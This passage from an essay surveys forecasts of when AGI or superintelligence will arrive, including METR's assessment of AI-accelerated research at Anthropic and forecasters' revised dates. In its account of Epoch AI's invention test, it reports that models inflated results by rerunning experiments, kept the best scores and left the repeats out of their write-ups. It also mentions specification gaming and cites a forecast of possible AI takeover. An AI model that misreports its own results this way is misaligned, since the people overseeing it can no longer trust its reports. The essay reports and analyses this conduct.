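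The survey is also old for this field. Since AAAI published it, the time horizon of the best public models has grown from about one hour to 27 hours. Planning has probably changed the most of the listed weaknesses. The low share of company researchers among respondents may also matter, because they see new models first, although they have more reason to believe in their employers' products.

### A sudden discovery

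The researcher Steven Byrnes agrees with LeCun that language models won't reach superintelligence, but expects a much more abrupt change when another kind of AI does. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) revives an older scenario in which a small team builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computation.

His argument starts from the human brain:

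1. People invented language, farming, science and computers without a teacher, using brains of much the same design as those of their ancestors 30,000 years ago. So there is a general method for working things out from scratch.
2. Language models acquire most of their abilities by imitating what people have already worked out. They therefore show little about how hard the brain's method would be to build.
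3. A brain runs on about 20 watts and learns from one lifetime of experience, so the method can't need enormous amounts of computation or data.
4. Once somebody has a rough version that does anything impressive, little work remains. Byrnes guesses at no more than about 30 person-years, which a team of 60 could complete in six months.

The first step is sound, and the third is at least plausible. In earlier work, Byrnes estimated that a program as capable as a person could probably run on a single gaming graphics card. The second step is harder to accept than it was in 2025. Models trained by reinforcement learning find solutions that nobody has written down, and few people would now call the proof of the Riemann hypothesis imitation.

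The fourth step is the weakest, because new technologies usually need years of improvement before they beat the old ones. The transformer's advantage over older networks was modest at small scales and grew as computation increased, which is the opposite of what Byrnes expects from the next method. He can reply that nuclear weapons were far more powerful than ordinary explosives from the start, and that a brain-like method might have a comparable advantage. The data centres that companies have built for language models would also give such a method a large hardware overhang.

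LeCun rejects this scenario even though he also expects a new paradigm. According to 박, he thinks AI will improve gradually in many fields, so no system with superhuman powers could suddenly appear.

### The same missing idea, different dates

People who think something is missing don't agree on when somebody will find it. The table puts their dates next to Amodei's.

| Who and when | What is missing | Milestone | Expected date |
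|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, February 2026 | Probably nothing | A "country of geniuses" | 2027 to 2029 |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | Memory, continual learning, asking good questions | AGI | 2028 to 2029 |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | Generalising as well as people do | AI that learns like a person and becomes superhuman | 2030 to 2045 |
| Byrnes, June 2025 | A brain-like method of learning | Superintelligence | About 2030 to 2050 |

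The date for Sutskever comes from his estimate of "five to twenty" years. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q how will AGI be built* criticises this estimate because he gave no evidence for it and occasionally admitted that nobody knows how to build AGI. The criticism is fair, but a fifteen-year range is a reasonable way to express that ignorance. Byrnes is equally open about his estimate of "5 to 25 years", which he calls a guess.

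Around the beginning of 2026, Hassabis said that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) reports that in April he thought AGI very likely within five years, then said three to five years in June and two to three in October. The latest year in his range therefore moved from 2031 to 2029 in six months. He still thinks Google DeepMind has technical limits to overcome, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026), but he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he saw hard problems and no impossible ones.

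The need for a breakthrough delays a forecast only by as long as the forecaster expects to wait for it. Hassabis thinks something is missing but expects it soon, so he gives almost the same date as Amodei, who thinks nothing is missing. Byrnes agrees with Hassabis that something is missing, but their latest dates are about 20 years apart.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, perhaps the best-known critic of language models, has made a prediction that is easier to check. He thinks neural networks will stay unreliable in unfamiliar situations unless developers combine them with explicit symbols and rules. In December 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do fewer than eight of ten difficult tasks. They include writing a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Another is turning written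 mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, which AI can now do for very long proofs. We can't infer much about Marcus's confidence from the bet, however, because he risked $2,000 against Brundage's $20,000. At those stakes, it was worth taking even if he thought he had only a 10% chance of winning.

### What counts as new

Reasoning models make it hard to say whether the sceptics who argued in 2023 that AI needed a new paradigm have already been proved right. If these models are a new paradigm, the sceptics were right, and the paradigm arrived within about a year without visibly delaying progress. If they are a refinement of language models, the sceptics underestimated how far the old paradigm could go.

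The two camps classify reasoning models in the opposite way to what one might expect. Amodei, the best-known defender of scaling, described training by reinforcement learning as a paradigm shift in a January 2025 essay on the Chinese company DeepSeek. Sutskever argues for a return to research, but *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025) lists his periods as an age of research from 2012 to 2020, an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025, and another age of research from 2026, each give or take a few years. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, near the end of his age of scaling.

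In July 2025 Marcus argued that models that write and run code to check their answers showed he was right to call for symbols and rules. On that view, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis supports him too, since a neural network proposed the steps and Lean checked them by strict rules. Amodei could just as easily describe Lean as a source of checkable answers for reinforcement learning.

By Kuhn's standard, reasoning models are a breakthrough within the existing paradigm. They use the same transformers as earlier language models, start with the same training on text, and adjust their weights in much the same way. LeCun's world models might not meet that demanding standard either. They are also large neural networks that learn by prediction, and researchers had published early versions before AAAI's survey. If one led to AGI, people who say AGI requires a new paradigm and people who say it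 doesn't could both claim to have been right.

A prediction about a missing ability is easier to check than one about a paradigm. If a model works at a company for six months and improves as much as a new employee would, continual learning is no longer missing, whether or not the method counts as a new paradigm. Past cases don't show a consistent delay from missing abilities. Reasoning improved quickly because language models were already good enough for reinforcement learning to work on them. Researchers have been trying to prevent catastrophic interference since 1989, and AI has become far more capable since then without a general solution.

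## Can AI systems make the breakthroughs themselves?

Forecasts of when a missing idea will be found are usually based on how quickly people have found such ideas in the past. If AI can find them too, the wait could be shorter than those forecasts imply, because each improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this as leading, "given enough compute", to an AI system that designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic adds that this hasn't happened yet and isn't inevitable.

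### The research feedback loop

A required breakthrough with a hazard rate of 2% a year has a median wait of about 35 years. If AI raises the hazard rate, the wait shrinks:

| What happens to the hazard rate | Median wait |
|---|---|
| It stays at 2% a year | 35 years |
| It doubles at once, then stays at 4% | 17 years |
| It doubles every five years | 13 years |
| It doubles every year | 5 years |

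A 35-year forecast based on how long people would need could therefore be three decades too long. But the hazard rate rises only if AI improves at the work the breakthrough requires. A model that writes code ten times faster but never produces a good idea may hardly raise it.

One limit on the loop is computation. Researchers have to test their ideas, and in AI this usually means training models. Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the newsletter Beyond Imitation, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood Research. As Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives it, the pace of software progress is proportional to

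(labour)^0.55 × (computation for experiments)^0.45.

If AI lets researchers do ten times as much work with the same chips, progress becomes about 3.5 times as fast. A thousand times as much work makes it only 45 times as fast. The exponents behind these estimates are rough, and the real limit could be stricter, since a team with no free chips gains nothing from another idea it can't test.

The other limit is that researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability also doubles the speed of research, and that the first doubling takes 12 months. If each further doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the one before, the next takes 9 months, then about 7, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If each takes three times as much work as the one before, the next takes 18 months, then 27, so progress slows even if AI does all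 the research. Chalmers's proportionality thesis in effect assumes that difficulty grows slowly enough for progress not to slow in this way.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence on whether this loop has started comes from METR, which published an assessment of AI research at Anthropic on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computation, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models for the work.

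The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. This matters because a company can use a model for research long before the public sees it. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try those models itself. METR worked from records and employees' accounts.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. The published part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index:

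| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The third row is a better measure of the uncertainty because, as Brinsa reports, METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the figure in the last row may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

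METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

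Outsiders cannot check the 80%. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its stated reason was that the details could help rival companies speed up their own work. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But the analysis of bottlenecks is among the redacted parts, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the feedback loop.)

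The published scores also fit another explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous thread begun in 2024, notes that the public index shows OpenAI's models improving about twice as fast from 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Anthropic's models showed a similar speedup only in late 2025. Each company has sped up only once. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

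This explains the timing well, and it would also explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers. It is compatible with METR's view of late 2025. METR's guess about October 2026 holds only if AI's help had become the main reason for the faster pace by then. METR may well have seen good evidence of this, but readers can't check it.

### What a 1.7-fold acceleration requires

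Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of about 1.7. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, it contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Saying that AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast is a much stronger claim than saying it makes employees 1.7 times as productive, because employees' work is only one of the things that drive progress.

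Suppose that training computation and better methods normally contribute equally to progress, and that labour and experiments contribute equally to better methods.

1. If training computation keeps growing at its old pace, better methods have to arrive 2.4 times as fast to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast, since the average of 1 and 2.4 is 1.7.
2. With the same computation for experiments, methods improve with the square root of labour. A 2.4-fold pace therefore takes 2.4², or nearly six times, as much labour.
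3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so even this gain in labour will not sustain the pace for long.

Conversely, if employees become 1.7 times as productive, the search for methods becomes √1.7, or about 1.3, times as fast, and overall progress speeds up by only about 15%.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does a similar calculation and concludes that AI might need to provide a tenfold gain in labour to double the overall pace. Cotra compares this gain to putting Anthropic's researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, because they would get in each other's way and duplicate work.

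In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October. Cotra finds this surprisingly close to the calculated tenfold figure, but stresses that the calculated figure is very uncertain. Both numbers could also be too high.

### Tadepalli's objections

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, then had second thoughts. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) begins with the limits of what METR measured. Faster AI research brings a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) closer, but doesn't show that such a system would quickly lead to AI that beats top experts at everything. Progress in other fields may depend on data that nobody can collect from inside an AI company, such as how patients respond to a treatment or how a negotiation turns out.

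Lifland and colleagues model this step as more AI research, which a SAR would do faster than people. This is a reasonable assumption for abilities that a computer can score. For other abilities it is a guess, and Tadepalli is right that METR's findings give no reason to change one's mind about it. He calls a bottleneck in those abilities plausible but doesn't claim to have shown that one exists.

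His second objection is that METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used to train models, but not in the computation used for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, doubling the computation for experiments relative to the old trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, without any help from AI. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic must have increased this computation, because a company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they have more ideas to test. By his later calculation, accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

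Tadepalli infers the extra computation from an incentive, which is weaker evidence than a measurement. And if Anthropic assigned the chips to research because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused some of the gain he credits to computation. His distinction is still useful for predicting the loop's future, because a company can give every researcher a better model overnight but has to wait for new chips or take them from other uses.

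Tadepalli also finds the self-reports implausible. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model) defines such a gain precisely. A fourfold gain means that the company would be equally happy if it had no AI assistance but its employees did four hours of work in every hour, including time in meetings. By this definition, a 12-fold or even a sevenfold gain has strange consequences.

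By Greenblatt's formula, a company whose AI made its researchers seven times as fast would do research about 2.9 times as fast overall (7^0.55 ≈ 2.9). It could then lose 91% of its experimental computation and still do research as quickly as it would without AI. By Tadepalli's calculation, the company would also rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up the AI, though he doubts that many of those researchers would agree.

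OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 30% of their team's computation, or 40% of its staff. With 30% less computation, research runs at 0.7^0.45, or 85%, of its former pace, and researchers have to work about 1.3 times as fast to make up the difference. In the model, that increase in researchers' speed raises the overall rate of progress by only 10 to 12%.

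There are good reasons to think 1.3 is too low for Anthropic. OpenAI's question compares two generations of AI, so it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed, and Tadepalli himself expects the true gain to be somewhat higher. Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, bases his estimate on output instead of opinions. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him, and that assumption about the code is a large one, since AI can easily produce long-winded code.

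METR treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence and did not rely on them. In a separate survey published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but said the value of the work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Both figures can be accurate, because someone who writes three times as many reports, half of which nobody needs, has worked much faster without producing three times as much value.

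Finally, Tadepalli points to Google DeepMind, which had fallen behind but caught up in public tests during 2026. If AI's help with research now decided who leads, the companies with the best internal models should have moved further ahead. He grants that a gap may remain among unreleased models. DeepMind may also have gained from its own AI, or from ideas that spread between companies, so this is the weakest of his objections.

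Estimates of AI's effect from the self-reports and the survey range from about a tenth faster to nearly twice as fast. METR's access is a reason to favour the upper half. Even the lower figure means the loop has started. That speedup would shorten a ten-year wait by about a year if it stayed constant, and by more if AI kept improving.

### Inventing a training method

All these estimates cover research as a whole, much of which is programming. The AI researchers Owen (2024) interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. AI could therefore double the pace of progress by helping people test their own ideas, while contributing few new ones.

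*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of invention by Epoch AI. Epoch chose a training method that people had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the paper. Each model got 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips, no internet access, and the task of inventing a method that would beat a strong existing one. The models had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

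GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, while Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's figure rises to 35% if you ignore that its method slowed down training. Its small improvement also seems to have come from methods it already had access to.

Both models inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. If a useless method scores between 49 and 51 depending on luck, the best of ten runs will probably beat a baseline of 50. The models' working shows that they had identified this effect, but Sol's write-up left out the repeats and Fable's mentioned them only in passing. A person would therefore have to check every result, which cancels some of the time AI saves.

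Epoch AI then ran the test on two newer models that had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial copy of the human one, but its output didn't give the source of the idea. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the human method and stopped after several bad results. None of these runs matched the published result, even when Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the original paper, so having the idea was not the only difficulty.

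The test covers one successful invention. Most human teams with 3,000 hours of computing would not have found anything as good either, and nobody publishes failed projects. The test is better evidence that AI could not yet replace a strong research team than that AI has no original ideas.

Other tests had similar results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026), agents worked on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The accompanying article, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, says agents lack creativity and judgment and suggests that more targeted training might supply them.

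AI systems show signs of progress on narrower tasks. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened the training schedule, from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. Fable improved a stronger starting program that neither of them could improve, and set a record. Its changes included better use of the graphics chip, which is clever engineering but far from a new paradigm.

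### Results in theoretical computer science

In the same month as Epoch AI's disappointing test, AI overturned two assumptions that computer scientists had relied on for decades. The first concerned the 3SUM problem, which is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious methods take about n² steps for n numbers, and most experts believed that no method could lower the exponent. They also believed that no method could lower the exponent in n³ for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places. Researchers had shown that many other problems were hard if one of these two beliefs was true.

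Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (October 2026), lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened. The practical gain is tiny. For a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves about 1% of the steps, before counting any extra work the method needs. The result matters much more for theory, because other researchers had built on the assumption that no such method existed.

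In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects all the points of a network. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have had a method whose average running time grows only in proportion to the network's size, but it relies on random choices. Nobody had matched that speed without randomness. In a passage Scott Aaronson quotes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the three researchers wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically GPT-6.2 Astra, and that their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

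So AI can have original ideas, at least in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The contrast with Epoch AI's test has several likely causes. The models differed, since an unreleased one refuted the two assumptions and a later one found the spanning-tree algorithm. Researchers and companies can also try AI on hundreds of open problems and publish the successes, whereas Epoch AI chose its problem in advance. Finally, a model can check a step in a proof by reasoning alone, but testing a training method requires an experiment that may take days and give a noisy answer.

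### Solving a problem and founding a paradigm

People had already posed all of these problems and agreed on what would count as a solution. In Kuhn's terms, solving such problems is puzzle-solving, even when they are as hard as the Riemann hypothesis. A new paradigm changes which questions researchers ask and what they accept as an answer.

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (11 September 2026), 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, accepted that AI can now solve major problems. But they argued that the real goal is understanding, for which a solution is only a proxy, and that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

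An older example shows how solving a problem differs from founding a field. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula built from arithmetic and roots solves equations of the fifth degree. A few years later Évariste Galois worked out which equations such formulas can solve, and why, by studying the symmetries among an equation's solutions. His explanation grew into group theory, which mathematicians and physicists now use for problems unrelated to such equations. An AI system that produced only Abel's proof would have answered the question about fifth-degree equations, but it would not have started group theory.

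The two abilities overlap, since Galois was also working on a posed problem. AI's proofs may contain ideas of this kind that people have not yet extracted. Alman and Vassilevska Williams strengthened the result they received, which suggests they understood something in it beyond the original proof.

Understanding may matter less in AI research than it does to the medallists. Researchers adopted the transformer because it scored better than older designs and trained faster, and they still can't fully explain why large language models work so well. They can state the problem of finding a method that reaches the same score with a hundredth of the computation, and they can check a proposed answer, even if that answer would start a new paradigm. An AI system could find such a method by trial and error without being able to explain it.

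This approach is harder to apply to abilities that nobody can measure well, such as generalising as people do, because somebody first has to design a good test. The limit on computation is also an obstacle, because small experiments can miss a method that helps only in very large models. In the near term, AI is therefore more likely to discover a shortcut that works on small models than a paradigm whose benefits appear only after a full-size training run.

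## What dates do forecasters give now?

Within two weeks of METR's assessment of Anthropic, several well-known forecasters moved their forecasts earlier. The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, made the biggest change. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They gave AI that beats top experts at virtually everything (TED-AI) a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

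Mowshowitz agreed with the direction but worried that some people were taking it too far. He put the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told Dwarkesh Patel that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030.

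Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has a longer timeline. He reportedly gives an intelligence explosion a 20% chance before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. The economist John Quiggin is more doubtful, and writes in *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026) that superhuman AI is 20 years away, "like fusion power". He is joking that the date never gets closer, and most of the post reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, so the figure is more an expression of doubt than a forecast.

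The table adds Metaculus and the standing panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Probability or median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takeover | Possible within 6 to 12 months |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
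| Mowshowitz | 18 November 2026 | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | November 2026 | Superintelligence | By 2030 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | Median November 2030 |
| Erdil | Late 2026 | Intelligence explosion | 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Late 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Quiggin | 19 October 2026 | Superhuman AI | "20 years away" |
| Superforecasters on the panel | April to May 2026 | AGI | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
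| Experts on the panel | April to May 2026 | AGI | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |

The Metaculus, Quiggin and panel forecasts are older than METR's assessment, so their age may explain part of the spread. The November forecasts also overrepresent people who changed their minds, because those who didn't had little reason to write about it.

Anthropic has predicted an even earlier date. It expects "powerful AI", meaning roughly AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, by early 2027, which is only weeks away. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* judged the prediction unlikely to come true.

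### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Project starts from a computer model and then adjusts the result by judgement. As the AI Futures Project described it in December 2025, the model has three stages:

1. It estimates when AI could replace a company's entire coding staff, a milestone called an Automated Coder.
2. It estimates how long AI then takes to match the best human researcher's "research taste", or skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. AI that can do both is a SAR.
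3. It simulates AI improving itself from there to TED-AI and superintelligence.

The original method for the first stage was to extend the trend in METR's time horizons and guess how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo thought a horizon of one working year at 80% reliability would be enough, and that the horizon was doubling every four months. The best 80% horizon at the time was about an hour and a half. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or some 1,300 times as long. That is between ten and eleven doublings, which would take about three and a half years and end in autumn 2029.

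In this simple calculation, the assumed doubling time matters more than the required horizon. Using Kokotajlo's previous horizon of three years would add only about six months, while using his previous doubling time of five and a half months would add about 16 months.

The model then adjusts the straight-line projection. Companies can't keep increasing their computing power and staff at the present rate, which makes the date later, while AI's help with research makes it earlier. The model also assumes that time horizons will grow faster than exponentially, because AI should one day beat people at tasks of any length and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. In December, dropping that assumption delayed Kokotajlo's date for an Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

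Since nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, Lifland and colleagues added two more methods in August. One extrapolates AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A factor of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they track the part above 1. Kokotajlo estimated that the factor was 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that the factor would be 20 when an Automated Coder arrived. The part above 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts its arrival in May 2028.

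All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him slightly more confident. But the same person guessed the inputs each time, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. The dates also varied more between forecasters than between methods. The median dates for an Automated Coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Brendan Halstead) and January 2030 (Eli Lifland). Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

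The third stage puts numbers on Chalmers's proportionality thesis by estimating whether each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the one before. In December the forecasters estimated that if only research taste improved, each doubling would take 20% longer in the median case. The doublings became faster in 38% of the simulations. An intelligence explosion therefore isn't built into the model, although growing computing power can still carry AI to superintelligence without one. The forecasters have little direct evidence about research taste, so they estimated how quickly it improves from how quickly AI had passed through the human range of ability on other tasks.

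### From 2027 to the 2030s and back

In a note added later to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Many readers had taken the title as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began writing but had slipped to 2028 by the time they published. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explains that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting.

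The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the two men's median dates for AGI, by which they mean roughly TED-AI. The last row applies the shift of about a year and a half they reported in April.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | What moved them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 | Lifland: faster progress on benchmarks than expected |
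| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Kokotajlo: an argument about the gap between benchmarks and real work. Lifland: faster progress, and early results from the model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Mainly corrections to the model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons |

The shift to the 2030s came mostly from changes to the model and its inputs rather than from AI itself. In the December version of the model, the date for full automation of coding was about five years later than in the version behind *AI 2027*. About two of those years came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. The old model had left out the fact that improvements get harder to find, and it had a bug. Slower expected growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and counting the computation that experiments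 need added about another. New estimates of other inputs, mostly related to time horizons, added the last year.

Several newspapers nevertheless reported that a leading expert now expected dangerous AI to arrive later. They compared the most likely year in the 2025 forecast with the median from the new model. This exaggerated the change, because the median can be later than the most likely year even within a single forecast.

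The dates moved earlier again because METR's revised tasks showed time horizons growing faster, and new models kept up the fast trend. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario. They later raised the figure to about 75%.

Then came November. In August Kokotajlo had given a SAR a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and he was the most bullish of the authors. His version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November, which is what the authors infer from METR's assessment. They then estimated a date for a SAR in several new ways, including these:

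| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Keep only the simulations that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The February date is the least trustworthy. It relies on simulations that the model had rated very unlikely, and a model that gave such a low probability to what happened may be wrong in other ways too. The authors looked for the mistake but reached no firm conclusion. The straight-line method is more persuasive because it doesn't assume that AI's help will keep growing, though it still depends on METR having measured the recent pace correctly.

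None of these revisions followed from a new idea in AI. Even reasoning models affected the dates only through their measured results. In February 2025, five months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, Kokotajlo moved his median to a later date. In December he thought reinforcement learning had probably caused the faster trend since 2024 and expected that boost to fade. He also wondered whether to model new paradigms as a hazard rate, meaning a yearly chance that the trend changes.

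In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote that if AI fully automated AI research before 2028, the cause would probably be a large breakthrough that broke the trend. The AI Futures Project now expects roughly that outcome but doesn't cite a breakthrough. If it happens, either Greenblatt was too pessimistic about existing methods or a company has made a breakthrough that outsiders don't know about.

### Metaculus and the expert panel

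Metaculus forecasters also moved their date later, then earlier again. In February 2025, the median on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030. By the end of October it was June 2033, according to the figure shown beside a related question by Anthony (2020), and by late July 2026 it was November 2030. The forecast covers a very wide range of dates. In October 2025, the middle half of the probability ran from October 2028 to June 2045.

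The question is stricter than its title suggests, because the system also has to control a robot that can assemble a model car from written instructions. The median forecast on an easier question, about a "weakly general" system, was September 2027 in the same July data.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AGI more than 20 years after the AI Futures Project expects TED-AI. Different milestones can't explain the gap, because the panel's definition of AGI is less demanding than TED-AI. It requires an AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and allows the AI to cost up to five times as much as a person.

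The panel's median date of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Experts gave that an 80% chance, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%. On the same assumption, they gave a 75% chance of AGI by 2065. Interpolating between the two dates puts the overall chance at 50% in about 2057. This is approximate, since it combines the medians of two separate answers.

Two things push the panel's date later. The panel predicted when more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after somebody builds it, and it answered six months before METR's assessment.

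The panel seems to expect recent trends to slow sharply. Its median expert thought AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030, and its median superforecaster said 2028. In April 2026, AI could complete tasks of an hour and a half at that success rate. If that length doubles every four months, it will reach eight hours in about ten months. The panel's experts have been too cautious before. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, they expected a score of 33% on a hard programming test by the end of 2030, but GPT-5.2 reached 33% on one set of its problems soon after the survey closed.

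The institute also asked how large AI's overall impact would be by 2040, using a ten-level scale. Level 10, the closest to a Singularity, is a change as large as the rise of humans. Experts gave it an 11% chance and superforecasters 8.5%. Both groups thought AI would most likely be about as important as electricity.

### The surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has run the best-known surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Each survey covered two milestones: machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the full automation of all occupations.

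| Survey | Responses | Median for every task | Median for all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The last survey can therefore support a forecast of about 20 years from now or one of 90 years. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the difference to adoption, because full automation also requires companies to use the machines. But AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. It called an occupation automatable once somebody could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people.

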